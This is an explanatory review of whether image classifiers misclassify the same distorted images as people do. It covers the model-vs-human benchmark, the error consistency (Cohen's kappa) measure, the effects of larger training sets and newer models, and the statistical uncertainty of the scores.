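# Does robustness training make image classifiers err on the same distorted images as people?

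## What does it mean for people and networks to make the same errors?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns the name of a category, such as "dog" or "airplane". The best classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of simple numerical operations with millions of adjustable settings. Training adjusts those settings on labelled photographs until the network's answers agree with the labels. These networks match or beat people in accuracy on ordinary photographs, and now on many altered ones too.

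A person and a network can be equally accurate but make different errors. Suppose each misnames 20 pictures out of 100. They may have misnamed the same 20, or two sets of 20 with no pictures in common. Overlap would suggest that the same things make a picture hard for both. Vision scientists care about this because many of them use networks as models of human vision. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) also points to medicine and law as fields where people need to know whether a network judges information as they do.

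Error consistency is the usual measure of how much two observers' errors overlap. It measures how often both are right or both are wrong on the same image, after correcting for the agreement expected from their accuracies alone.

Engineers can keep a network's accuracy up when images change by adding altered copies of the training images to the training set (data augmentation), or by training on images altered, within a fixed limit, to mislead the network as much as possible (adversarial training). Such robustness training may raise accuracy without making the network's errors more like people's. To test this, researchers need people's answers to the same images and a measure of error similarity that does not rise merely because accuracy does.

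### Networks and distorted images

Most comparisons with people use convolutional networks or vision transformers. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image. Each filter responds to a local pattern, such as an edge, and later layers combine the responses into larger patterns. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) presents evidence that these networks rely heavily on surface texture. It disputes the common account that they combine edges into wheels and windows, and then combine these into a car. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, and its layers can combine information from any two patches, however far apart.

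Most of the networks in these comparisons learned from ImageNet, whose standard training set has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The categories are very specific, and more than a hundred are dog breeds.

Ordinary photographs are a poor test of shared errors because people and networks make too few errors on them. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) reports accuracy of about 96 percent on plain ImageNet photographs for both. At that rate, each misnames six or seven pictures out of 160, and two observers whose errors are unrelated would both be wrong on the same picture only once in every four sets of 160, on average. If neither makes any errors, the score is undefined because its formula divides by zero.

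Researchers therefore use photographs distorted by changes such as noise, blur, filtering, loss of contrast or restyling, which leave the object's true category the same. Machine learning researchers call these images out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that their statistics differ from those of the training set. Distortion makes both people and networks err again. Vision researchers also have a long history of using unnatural images. Physiologists discovered how single cells in the visual system respond by showing animals bars of light that don't occur in nature.

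People used to classify distorted images far more accurately than networks did, so accuracy alone could tell the two apart. But *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark built on newly devised distortions, found that the best models match or slightly surpass people, even on distortions that were probably absent from their training data. Because overall accuracy is now so close, researchers have to look at individual images to distinguish people from networks.

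### The experiment with people

The human data behind most of this research come from one laboratory in Tübingen and one procedure, which Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) described in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. Each trial lasts 2.2 seconds. A small square appears for 300 milliseconds to fix the viewer's gaze, followed by the image for 200 milliseconds. A mask of pink noise (a random pattern in which coarse structure is stronger than fine structure) then replaces the image for another 200 milliseconds. For the last 1.5 seconds, the viewer sees a grid of 16 icons and clicks on one. Five icons show animals (dog, cat, bird, bear and elephant), five show vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane), and six show household objects (chair, clock, bottle, knife, oven and keyboard). Viewers who are unsure have to guess, and chance accuracy is 6.25 percent.

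The human brain has many feedback connections, through which later stages of processing act on earlier ones, while most classifiers pass the image forward only once. The experiments therefore show people each image briefly and follow it with a mask, which limits what feedback can contribute but cannot remove it altogether. The human answers describe what people recognise at a glance, and people might well do better with more time.

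In the 2018 data, each viewer saw a different random selection of images, so the data give good estimates of accuracy but can't show whether two people fail on the same picture. For *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) collected new data in which several people judged exactly the same images, and added existing data of that kind for three of the datasets. They released the combined data as the model-vs-human benchmark, which has 85,120 trials from 90 observers on 17 datasets.

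The experiments used a few observers who each completed many trials, as is common in laboratory studies of perception, rather than a large online crowd. After an eyesight test, the observers sat in a darkened room at a measured distance from a calibrated screen and practised on 320 undistorted pictures. They received corrections during practice but not during the experiment, so they could not learn the right answers for distorted images. Four people judged each of the twelve graded datasets, completing 1,120 or 1,280 trials each, and between five and ten people judged each of the other five datasets.

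The graded datasets each apply one kind of distortion at several strengths, except for three that have only an original and an altered version. The remaining five each apply a single manipulation at a fixed strength.

| Dataset | What the manipulation does | Levels, including the original |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | Removes colour | 2 |
| Opponent colour | Swaps each colour for its opposite at equal luminance | 2 |
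| Power equalisation | Gives every image the same, average mix of coarse and fine detail | 2 |
| Rotation | Turns the image by 90, 180 or 270 degrees | 4 |
| Phase noise | Splits the image into waves and shifts each at random, by up to 180 degrees | 7 |
| Contrast | Shrinks the difference between light and dark, down to 1 percent | 8 |
| Uniform noise | Lowers contrast to 30 percent, then adds a random value to each pixel | 8 |
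| Low-pass filtering | Blurs the image, which removes fine detail | 8 |
| High-pass filtering | Subtracts a blurred copy, which leaves only fine detail | 8 |
| Eidolon I, II and III | Scrambles the image; I preserves local structure, III does not, II lies between | 8 each |
| Sketch | Shows drawings of objects in place of photographs | single |
| Stylized | Replaces the image's texture with the style of a painting | single |
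| Edge | Keeps only the lines that an edge detector finds | single |
| Silhouette | Shows the object as a black shape on white | single |
| Cue conflict | Combines the shape of one object with the texture of another | single |

Some of these levels are too easy or too hard to be useful. The benchmark's scores exclude the undistorted level of each graded dataset and every level at which people average below 20 percent correct, because comparing a network with people who are guessing is uninformative. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, examined 65 distortion conditions from the same data and found that people were reliably above chance in only 54.

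Cue-conflict images have no clear right answer. One might show a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues told their viewers to click on the object they saw and that no answer was right or wrong. When Geirhos and colleagues computed error consistency on these images in 2020, they counted the shape as correct, so "elephant" became an error. By that rule, people were correct on 62 to 86 percent of the images, and the networks on 12 to 27 percent. A network's low accuracy on this dataset therefore reflects a preference for texture as much as any failure to recognise objects.

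### From 1,000 classes to 16

People cannot choose among 1,000 categories in a second and a half, and few could name a hundred breeds of dog even with unlimited time. An ImageNet network assigns a probability to each of its 1,000 classes and has no single output for "dog". The comparison therefore needs a rule that turns the 1,000 probabilities into one choice among the 16 icons.

The rule relies on WordNet, a database of English words that records which things are kinds of others. Of the 1,000 classes, 227 fall under one of the 16 categories, and the rule leaves out the rest. It averages the probabilities of the classes in each category, and the category with the highest average becomes the network's answer.

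The 2018 experiments summed the class probabilities within each category, which favored categories with many classes. Averaging them removes that advantage. If a network spread its probability evenly over all 1,000 classes, the sum would make its answer "dog" because ImageNet contains so many breeds, whereas the average would make all 16 categories tie. Geirhos and colleagues also considered retraining each network's last layer on the 16 categories. They decided against it because training involves many choices that could bias the comparison, and because in some networks the last layer holds more than half of the adjustable settings.

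### How the score works

After a person and a network classify the same images, each answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. This gives two columns of scores, with one row per image. The number of categories is not used after this step.

The observed agreement is the share of images that both observers get right or both get wrong. This number is misleading on its own, because two observers who are each right on 95 percent of the images must agree on at least 90 percent of them, even if they never fail on the same image.

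The correction asks how often two unrelated observers with the same accuracies would agree. Write p1 for the first observer's accuracy and p2 for the second's. If their errors have nothing to do with each other, both are right with probability p1·p2 and both are wrong with probability (1 − p1)(1 − p2), so that

expected agreement = p1·p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2).

Error consistency is the agreement beyond that level, as a fraction of the most that could lie beyond it:

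kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Statisticians call this quantity Cohen's kappa, after Jacob Cohen, who published it in 1960. Social scientists and doctors had long used it to check whether two raters agree. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues applied it to right and wrong answers and called it "error consistency". They conceded that the name is slightly imprecise because shared successes also count, but when both observers are mostly right, the few errors are the informative cases. A kappa of 1 means that the two observers succeed and fail on exactly the same images, 0 means that they agree only as often as chance would predict, and a negative value means that they agree less often than that.

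Suppose a person and a network classify the same 160 images, and the person gets 120 right and the network 88. These accuracies, 75 and 55 percent, are close to the average accuracies on silhouettes in the 2020 paper, which were 75 percent for people and 54 percent for convolutional networks. The person's and the network's answers compare as follows.

| | Network right | Network wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
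| Person right | 72 | 48 | 120 |
| Person wrong | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 88 | 72 | 160 |

They agree on 72 + 24 = 96 images, so observed agreement is 96/160 = 0.60. Expected agreement is 0.75 × 0.55 + 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.4125 + 0.1125 = 0.525. Kappa is therefore (0.60 − 0.525) / (1 − 0.525) = 0.075 / 0.475, or about 0.16.

Out of 160 images, two unrelated observers with these accuracies would agree on 84, including 66 that both get right and 18 that both get wrong. The person and the network agree on 96, or 12 more. The largest possible excess is 76 (160 minus 84), so the score is 12/76, again about 0.16. The accuracies alone would produce most of the 60 percent agreement.

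Klein and colleagues also interpret kappa using a model in which one observer copies whether the other was right or wrong on some share of the images. On the rest, the copier succeeds or fails independently, with the same accuracy as the other observer. Kappa then equals the share of copied results, so copying on three images in ten would give a score of 0.3. This interpretation is exact when the two observers are equally accurate, or when the copied observer is right on exactly half of the images, whatever the copier's own accuracy. Otherwise the difference in accuracy distorts it. Unequal accuracies also keep the maximum score below 1, and the estimate is noisy with a few hundred images.

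In the benchmark, Geirhos and colleagues compute kappa separately for each person at each strength of each distortion, then average over strengths, people and datasets, weighting all 17 datasets equally. Pooling the strengths before computing kappa could make unrelated observers seem to agree more than chance predicts, simply because both do worse on heavily distorted images. For example, if two unrelated observers both score 90 percent on mildly blurred images and 30 percent on heavily blurred ones, their agreement within each group is pure chance and kappa is 0. If the two groups are the same size and are pooled, the observers agree on 70 percent of the images. Chance predicts 52 percent for two observers with an overall accuracy of 60 percent, so kappa is 0.375.

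### What a score licenses

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann introduced error consistency as evidence of whether two systems share a strategy, meaning the procedure that leads from an image to an answer. Two systems with the same strategy should make errors on the same images. By this argument, if their errors overlap no more than chance predicts, they do not share a strategy.

The argument also requires that errors depend on the image. If people missed pictures only because of blinks or slips of the mouse, no other observer could be expected to repeat their errors, and even two people with identical vision would have a consistency of 0. In fact, pairs of people agree well beyond chance on the same images, so a good part of their errors comes from the pictures. Their consistency is also well short of 1, so it would be unreasonable to expect a perfect score from a network. Human-to-human consistency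 therefore serves as the reference level, and the consistency gap is the difference between it and the consistency of people with a network.

Similar errors are necessary for a similar strategy but not sufficient, so a high score proves less than a low one. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compare the case to Quicksort and Mergesort, two well-known methods for sorting a list that work quite differently but always return the same result, so nobody could tell them apart from their output. In the same way, a person and a network might fail on the same photographs for different reasons. Some overlap also arises simply because some images are hard for almost any observer, such as a photograph in which a bird fills only a tiny corner of the frame.

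Error consistency also does not depend on which wrong answer each observer gives. If a person clicks "dog" for a blurred cat and a network answers "oven", both columns hold a 0 and the image counts as full agreement, just as it would if both had answered "dog". Xu and colleagues therefore also report misclassification agreement, which is how often two observers give the same wrong answer on the images they both get wrong.

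## How large is the gap, and have larger training sets narrowed it?

Geirhos and colleagues took the first measurements in 2020, on 16 convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet. The oldest was AlexNet, from 2012. Most of the others belonged to the ResNet, VGG and DenseNet families, which differ in the number of layers and how they connect. Ten people and all 16 networks classified the same cue-conflict, edge and silhouette images.

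On the cue-conflict images, pairs of people had an average error consistency of 0.331, compared with 0.068 between people and ResNet-50 (a common baseline network) and 0.080 between people and AlexNet. Scores between people and the networks were also close to zero on edge images, but higher on silhouettes.

The networks agreed with each other more than people did on all three datasets. The highest pairwise score was 0.793, between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which come from different families and have 121 and 18 layers. Agreement this high makes it less useful to combine several networks by vote, as engineers often do, because voting helps most when the networks make different errors.

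CORnet-S, a network modelled on the brain, did no better. It has feedback connections, and at the time it led Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks partly by how well they predict the activity of nerve cells in monkeys. Its error consistency was 0.066 with people, almost the same as ResNet-50's, and 0.711 with ResNet-50. Every pair of people had more consistent errors than any pairing of a person with CORnet-S.

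Better accuracy on ordinary photographs did not consistently bring the networks closer to people either. ImageNet accuracy explained less than 1 percent of the variation in error consistency on cue-conflict and edge images. On silhouettes it explained about 25 percent, and more accurate networks were more consistent with people. On undistorted ImageNet photographs, more accurate networks were less consistent with people, but only two people had judged those photographs.

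The scores are low partly because two observers with very different accuracies cannot agree on many images. People chose the shape on about 78 percent of the cue-conflict images, and ResNet-50 did so on 18 percent. Even if people had chosen the shape on every image where ResNet-50 did, the two would have agreed on only about 40 percent of the images, and kappa would have been about 0.12. ResNet-50's score is a little over half of that maximum. On edge images, the networks averaged 23 percent correct and people 87 percent, so the maximum kappa is below 0.1. The near-zero scores therefore mostly reflect how often the networks failed on images that people found easy, and are weak evidence about which images a more accurate network would miss.

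Silhouettes allow a fairer comparison. People classify 75 percent of them correctly. The paper reports an average of 54 percent for the networks, but the accuracies it lists for the 16 networks average 45 percent. With either average, kappa could be much higher than on the other two datasets.

Later networks recognise far more of these images, and some make errors much more like people's. The 2020 scores therefore no longer show what networks can do, but they are still a useful baseline for networks trained only on ImageNet.

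### Higher accuracy, but a persistent gap

In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues tested 52 networks on all 17 datasets of the model-vs-human benchmark. Twenty-four were standard convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Eight were trained without labels, mostly by matching altered copies of the same photograph, and five were adversarially trained. Another five were vision transformers, two of them trained on 14 million images.

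The remaining ten networks had all learned from much larger collections than ImageNet:

- Six were versions of BiT-M, which uses the ResNet design and 14 million labelled images.
- Two were versions of SWSL (short for "semi-weakly supervised learning"), which uses 940 million images, most of them with only loose labels.
- Noisy Student learned from 300 million images that another network had labelled.
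- CLIP learned to match 400 million images from the web with the text that accompanied them.

The best of these networks matched or exceeded human accuracy on most of the 17 datasets. Noisy Student classified 83 percent of the distorted images correctly, well above the human average, and the larger of the two vision transformers trained on 14 million images was also more accurate than people overall.

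On error consistency, by contrast, the highest-scoring network was CLIP at 0.281, considerably below the score for pairs of people. The table shows a selection of the 52 networks. Raw agreement is the observed agreement before correction for chance.

| Network | Training images | Accuracy on distorted images | Raw agreement with people | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.3 million | 43% | 0.597 | 0.165 |
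| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 56% | 0.665 | 0.208 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-L) | 1.3 million | 71% | 0.738 | 0.222 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-L) | 14 million | 73% | 0.744 | 0.206 |
| BiT-M (ResNet-101x1) | 14 million | 67% | 0.733 | 0.252 |
| SWSL (ResNet-50) | 940 million | 68% | 0.727 | 0.211 |
| SWSL (ResNeXt-101) | 940 million | 70% | 0.752 | 0.237 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 83% | 0.764 | 0.169 |
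| CLIP | 400 million | 71% | 0.758 | 0.281 |

Noisy Student had the highest accuracy of all 52 networks and the highest raw agreement with people. Its raw agreement was high because both it and people usually classified the images correctly. After the correction for chance, its score was 0.169, about the same as AlexNet's, and only seven networks scored lower. Noisy Student and people mostly made their errors on different images.

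The difference in accuracy cannot explain a kappa this low. If a person classifies 70 percent of a set of images correctly and a network 83 percent, kappa can still reach about 0.65. A network can therefore become more robust than people without starting to err on the same images.

### Twelve datasets and five datasets

Geirhos and colleagues found that more accurate networks made more human-like errors on some of the 17 datasets but not on others, a sharp division that the average across datasets does not show.

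On 12 datasets, the more robust networks were no more consistent with people than the less robust ones. The datasets were stylized, greyscale, opponent-colour, contrast, high-pass, phase-noise, power-equalisation, rotation, uniform-noise and three eidolon sets. The best networks were more accurate than people on these images, but the consistency gap was still large.

People were still more accurate than the networks on the other five: the sketch, silhouette, edge, cue-conflict and low-pass images. On these images, accuracy predicted error consistency almost perfectly. The networks trained on large datasets improved on both measures, and CLIP scored best, with the SWSL networks close behind.

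The improvement was largest on sketches. Geirhos and colleagues compared every network with every other network and with each person. The standard, self-supervised and adversarially trained networks and the vision transformers formed one large group that made similar errors, and people formed another. CLIP and SWSL fell between the two groups and were the first networks whose errors on any of these datasets were more like people's than like those of standard networks.

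Texture may explain what separates the five datasets from the twelve, since all five remove the object's surface texture or make it conflict with the object's shape. A network that relied on texture would do badly on them, and one that learned to use shape would become more accurate and more like people. Stylized images fit this account less well, because they also lose their original texture but belong with the twelve.

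The way kappa is calculated probably contributes as well. If people are right on 80 percent of a set of images, a network that is right on 30 percent can reach a kappa of at most 0.19, while one that is right on 70 percent can reach 0.74. On the five datasets, a more accurate network can therefore reach a higher kappa. On the twelve, the best networks are already more accurate than people, so any further gain in accuracy moves them further from the human level and lowers the maximum kappa.

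More room for a high kappa does not raise the score by itself, though, because unrelated errors give an expected kappa of 0 at any accuracy. The rise on the five datasets must therefore reflect some real overlap between the images that are hard for the networks and those that are hard for people, even if the size of the rise exaggerates how much the networks changed.

Whether the gap appears to be closing depends on which datasets are tested. In 2021, someone could have concluded from sketches alone that networks had nearly reached the human level, or from noise and contrast alone that nothing had changed. Because all 17 datasets count equally, the twelve datasets make up most of the overall score.

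### What more training data changed

Twelve of the 52 networks learned from more data than ImageNet provides. On average, they classified 70 percent of the distorted images correctly and had an error consistency of about 0.23 with people. The 24 standard convolutional networks averaged 53 percent and 0.19. Larger training sets were associated with much higher accuracy but only slightly higher consistency.

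Geirhos and colleagues tested this pattern with a regression, which estimates the contribution of several factors at once. The three factors were whether the training set was larger than ImageNet, whether the network was a transformer, and whether it had learned from labels. A large training set was the strongest predictor of error consistency. Transformers also scored slightly higher than convolutional networks. The effect of a large dataset depended on whether the network had learned from labels. Together these factors explained about half of the variation between networks.

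The regression puts training sets of 14 million and 940 million images in the same "large" category. It also cannot separate the effect of the number of images from the effects of other differences between the collections, such as where the images came from and who or what labelled them. Half of the twelve large-data networks are versions of BiT-M, so the result depends heavily on one family.

Larger training sets look less helpful when the networks compared share the same design. A standard ResNet-50 scored 0.208 on error consistency, and the SWSL version, trained on about 700 times as many images, scored 0.211. The extra data raised accuracy from 56 to 68 percent but barely changed error consistency. For vision transformers, going from 1.3 million to 14 million images raised accuracy slightly but lowered error consistency, from 0.222 to 0.206 for the large version and from 0.223 to 0.209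 for the medium one.

Differences of one or two hundredths may be noise. The two sets of transformers also came from different software libraries, so their training may have differed in other ways. But if the number of training images mattered most, it should have a clear effect in these pairs, and it does not.

BiT-M scored higher than SWSL with far less training data. Its six versions scored between 0.204 and 0.252, and the largest version did not score highest. Some adversarially trained networks scored about 0.24 with ImageNet alone, so a large dataset was not necessary to reach that range. The 2021 results support the claim that some networks trained on large datasets make more human-like errors, but not a general rule that more images bring errors closer to people's.

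### Why did CLIP score highest?

CLIP differed from a standard network in at least three ways. It was trained on more images, it learned from text instead of category labels, and it was a vision transformer. Geirhos and colleagues tried to find out which difference was responsible.

The number of images seemed an unlikely explanation, because Noisy Student had nearly as many as CLIP and scored poorly. The researchers pointed out that the two also differed in label quality, which weakens this comparison. Noisy Student's labels came from another network, while CLIP's text came from the web.

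The researchers therefore tested whether CLIP scored well only because it never learned from ImageNet's labels, about 6 percent of which are plainly wrong. They used CLIP to relabel all 1.3 million ImageNet training photographs, then trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on the new labels. One network learned from CLIP's top answer for each picture. Another learned from the full set of probabilities CLIP assigned to the categories, which also indicate what else the picture resembles.

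Neither network improved much on any measure, including error consistency. The second had learned to reproduce CLIP's probabilities on ImageNet almost exactly, so a failure to learn from the labels cannot explain the result. A network can apparently copy CLIP's answers on ordinary photographs without copying how CLIP behaves on distorted ones. This makes wrong labels an unlikely cause of the gap, but it does not show whether the variety of CLIP's 400 million training images matters, because the new networks saw only ImageNet photographs.

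The remaining possible explanations were the training method and the architecture. OpenAI had also released a version of CLIP that used a ResNet-50 instead of the vision transformer. It did poorly on all the distorted images except those with high-pass filtering, so learning from text was not enough by itself. The transformer design was not enough either, since the three vision transformers trained only on ImageNet scored between 0.216 and 0.223. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the combination of training method and architecture mattered.

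That conclusion rests on very few networks, and the versions of CLIP differed in more than one way. The experiments provide stronger evidence against simple explanations than for any particular alternative.

### The shortcut hypothesis

Networks with very different designs made similar errors, but changing the training data could alter those errors a good deal. Geirhos and colleagues suggested that the cause is shortcuts, which are patterns that happen to predict the right label in the training images but fail elsewhere. For example, if most pictures of boats contain water, a network can learn to answer "boat" whenever it detects water.

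According to this hypothesis, any sufficiently flexible network will learn the same shortcuts from the same training set. When a distortion makes a shortcut fail, all of these networks misclassify the same images. A more flexible architecture would not help, because it could still learn the same shortcuts. People did not learn to see from ImageNet, so there is no reason to expect them to err on the same images.

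The hypothesis makes two predictions that the researchers could check:

1. Two different networks trained on the same data should make more similar errors than two identical networks trained on different data.
2. A standard network should make errors more like those of another flexible network than like those of a network whose design prevents it from learning many of the shortcuts.

For the first, they compared ResNet-50 with VGG-16, which has a different design but the same training set, and then with a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet whose pictures have the textures of paintings. For the second, they compared ResNet-50 with a vision transformer and then with BagNet-9, which can only use evidence from tiny patches of the image, not how they fit together.

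| Error consistency of ResNet-50 with | Sketch | Stylized | Edge | Silhouette | Cue conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (different design, same data) | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet (same design, different data) | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Vision transformer (flexible) | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| BagNet-9 (limited to small patches) | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

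Both predictions held on all five datasets, but not equally well. Changing the training data made a large difference on stylized and edge images and almost none on silhouettes. On silhouettes, BagNet-9 was much less like ResNet-50 than the transformer was, but on cue-conflict images it was only slightly less like it. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged that the small difference on cue-conflict images might mean that the hypothesis is wrong.

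Some of the differences may simply reflect unequal accuracies, which lower the highest possible kappa. A network trained on restyled pictures should get many more stylized test images right than an ordinary ResNet-50 does, so the score of 0.09 probably overstates how different the two networks' errors are. These comparisons establish that training data shape errors. Shortcuts are one plausible reason, but the comparisons provide no direct evidence of which ones the networks share.

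If the hypothesis is right, the source of the training data should matter more than the quantity. That would help to explain Noisy Student's results. The network that labelled its 300 million images had learned from ImageNet and may have passed on the same shortcuts through its labels. CLIP, by contrast, learned from text that people had written about their pictures. This account fits the scores, but the 2021 study did not test it by training the same network on several large datasets that differed only in the source of their labels.

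### A much larger network

CLIP's record has since been beaten. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023), a Google team tested ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion adjustable settings, on the model-vs-human benchmark. The model had learned from about 4 billion images, and the team trained it further on ImageNet at three image sizes before testing each version.

ViT-22B set records for accuracy on distorted images, similarity to human accuracy and error consistency. It also had the highest shape bias yet measured in a network. One version chose the shape on 87 percent of the cue-conflict images it classified by shape or texture, compared with 96 percent for people and 20 to 30 percent for most networks.

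However, each record belonged to a different version. The version that took images 224 pixels wide was the most accurate, the 384-pixel version came closest to human accuracy, and the 560-pixel version had the highest error consistency. All three shared the same initial training, so a difference in image size was enough to make one version the most accurate and another the most human-like in its errors.

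ViT-22B's results make the 2021 ranking out of date and suggest that very large networks can keep narrowing the gap. They do not show how much of the improvement came from the training set, because the network was also far larger than its predecessors. In *Scaling vision transformers to 22 billion parameters*, a summary of the work for Google, Padlewski and Djolonga (2023) wrote that its object recognition was more similar to people's but that many important differences remained.

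### New distortions, and networks that beat the best observers

Results on the older benchmark have become harder to interpret as training sets have grown. ImageNet probably contains few noisy or blurred pictures, but a set of billions of web images contains many, so a network trained on the larger set might be accurate because it was trained on the same distortions. Geirhos and colleagues noted this problem in 2021. They thought CLIP's training data probably included plenty of greyscale and low-contrast images but was unlikely to include eidolon or cue-conflict ones.

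*LAION-C* was a response to this problem. Its six distortions are so artificial that they should be rare even on the web, and each comes in five strengths. The paper reports that its images are much less like those in LAION, a large public collection of web images, than are the images in an older, widely used test of noise, blur and similar changes.

Nineteen people each classified 600 images in the laboratory. They saw each one for 2.5 seconds, rather than the 200 milliseconds of the earlier experiments, and then had two seconds to choose among 16 categories. The researchers tested 58 vision models on the same distortions, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are vision-language models that accept pictures and text and answer in words. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five distortion strengths.

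| Distortion | What it does | Average person | Best person | Best vision model | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another picture of similar colour | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 42.8% | 34.9% |
| Glitched | Shifts parts of the image sideways and separates its colours | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% | 65.1% | 46.2% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the image in short, bent lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 37.0% |
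| Luminance checkerboard | Makes alternate squares much lighter or darker | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% | 80.1% | 84.4% |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the image with overlapping shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 54.2% | 60.9% |
| Stickers | Covers the image with small pieces of other pictures | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 36.5% | 38.1% |

The best vision model beat the best person on four of the six distortions, three of them by a wide margin. People kept a small lead on mosaics and were nearly level on glitched images. On vertical lines, the best model was ahead on average, but people did better than every model when the distortion was strongest. These results are more impressive for the models than the 2021 ones because people had over ten times as long to look.

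The accuracies alone suggest that people and networks use different information. The stickers cover up to about 92 percent of the object. The researchers think some models do well by using the small parts of the background that remain visible, and that people do not use these parts. They concluded that better performance on such images, once a sign of progress towards human vision, is now a sign of a less human-like approach.

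Error consistency only partly supports that conclusion. *LAION-C* reports scores between people and models of 0 to 0.4 in one place and 0.15 to 0.45 in another, and describes them as no better than those of older networks. The upper end is higher than CLIP's 0.281 in 2021, but the numbers are hard to compare because the images, categories and viewing times differed. *LAION-C* also calculates each model's score from a single list of human answers. If that list mixed weak and strong distortions, people and models would both have made more errors on the strong ones, and that shared difficulty would have raised the scores.

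A more serious limitation is that each image had only one human answer, so nobody can calculate how consistent people were with each other. The size of the consistency gap is therefore unknown. A score of 0.4 would be poor if pairs of people reached 0.8, but excellent if they reached 0.45.

There is even less evidence for vision-language models. *LAION-C* reports accuracies for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two 2024 models since replaced by newer ones, but no separate error consistency scores. They got 54 and 50 percent correct overall, above the average person's 47 percent but below the best person's 55 percent. On a different task, reading charts, *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) found that the error patterns of the models it tested resembled people's far less than those of two halves of the human participants resembled each other.

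## How far can an error consistency score be trusted?

Many of the comparisons between networks involve small differences in score. In the 2021 ranking, CLIP scored 0.281, which was 0.029 higher than the best BiT-M network, and the SWSL version of ResNet-50 beat the standard one by 0.003. Differences like these can mislead because people and networks classified a limited number of images, and other photographs would have given somewhat different scores. They can also mislead because the score depends on accuracy, even though its formula corrects for chance.

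### How much a few images matter

On a single set of 160 images, changing two of a network's answers can move kappa by almost as much as CLIP's lead. In the earlier example, a person got 120 images right, a network got 88 right, and kappa was 0.158. Suppose the network had got one more of the images that the person got right, and missed one more of the images that the person missed. Its accuracy would be the same, but the two would agree on 98 images instead of 96, and kappa would be 0.184. The benchmark's overall score is steadier because it averages over dozens of such sets.

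Researchers often published the error consistency score as a single number. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues simulated how far the score strays from 0 when two observers err independently. This shows whether a score is beyond chance, but not whether one network's score is really higher than another's. To test that, Klein and colleagues used the bootstrap, a standard method that imitates repeating an experiment by drawing new samples from the data already collected.

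The bootstrap draws 160 images at random from the original 160, putting each one back before the next draw, so some images appear several times and others not at all. Each image keeps both observers' results. The program then computes kappa on this new set. After many repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the kappa values form a 95 percent confidence interval. A standard large-sample formula, which should give much the same answer, puts the interval for the person and network in the example at about 0.02 to 0.30. That makes 160 images barely enough to show that these two agree beyond chance.

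### Planning an experiment

The bootstrap needs data, but researchers have to decide how many images to show before they have any. For this, Klein and colleagues turn their copying model into a simulator. If p1 is the accuracy of the copied observer and p2 that of the copier, who answers independently on the rest of the images, a chosen kappa requires

share copied = kappa × (p1 + p2 − 2·p1·p2) / (2·p1·(1 − p1)),

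accuracy on the rest = (p2 − share copied × p1) / (1 − share copied).

If we treat the network as copying the person, the example gives a copied share of 0.2 and an accuracy of 0.5 on the rest. A network that copied the person's result on 32 images and got half of the other 128 right would, on average, produce the table shown earlier. A program can simulate thousands of such experiments, and the spread of their kappas shows how precise a real experiment of that size would be.

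Klein and colleagues ran the simulation with two equally accurate observers and a true kappa of 0.5, the value at which intervals are widest. With 400 trials, the interval was still about 0.2 wide, about as large as the gap between people and networks on the model-vs-human benchmark. Width shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so halving it takes four times as many trials.

Intervals are even wider when the observers get nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong. If there are also few trials, the estimates are too low on average, because a resampled set may contain no errors by one observer. Kappa is then 0 regardless of how the other observer did, and these zeros lower the average.

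As a rule of thumb, Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer and an accuracy of about 75 percent, never above 90 percent. They also recommend that people get half of the images right, so that kappa equals the copied share. An experiment cannot meet both accuracy targets exactly. The 75 percent target has the advantage of keeping observers motivated.

The benchmark's graded datasets meet the 1,000-trial rule only in total across distortion strengths. The benchmark computes kappa separately for each strength, and a person who completed 1,280 trials on eight strengths saw 160 images at each.

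### What survives on the benchmark

Klein and colleagues put confidence intervals on the 2021 results by resampling the trials and repeating the benchmark's whole calculation each time. People were still more consistent with each other than networks were with people, but each network's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking.

Each of the 10,000 rounds also produced a new ranking, which the researchers compared with the original using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of networks that keep their order minus the share that swap. Tau averaged 0.88, so about 94 percent of pairs kept their order. (The paper gives this figure as 88 percent, which does not follow from its definition of tau.) The other 6 percent amounts to about 80 of the 1,326 pairs that the 52 networks form. The ranking is therefore reliable for the broad order of the networks but not for their exact places.

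Scores for a single distortion, such as phase noise in Klein and colleagues' example, are much less certain than the overall average. The networks' ranking also varies across the 17 datasets. A claim that a type of training helps with one distortion therefore needs more supporting data than a claim about the average.

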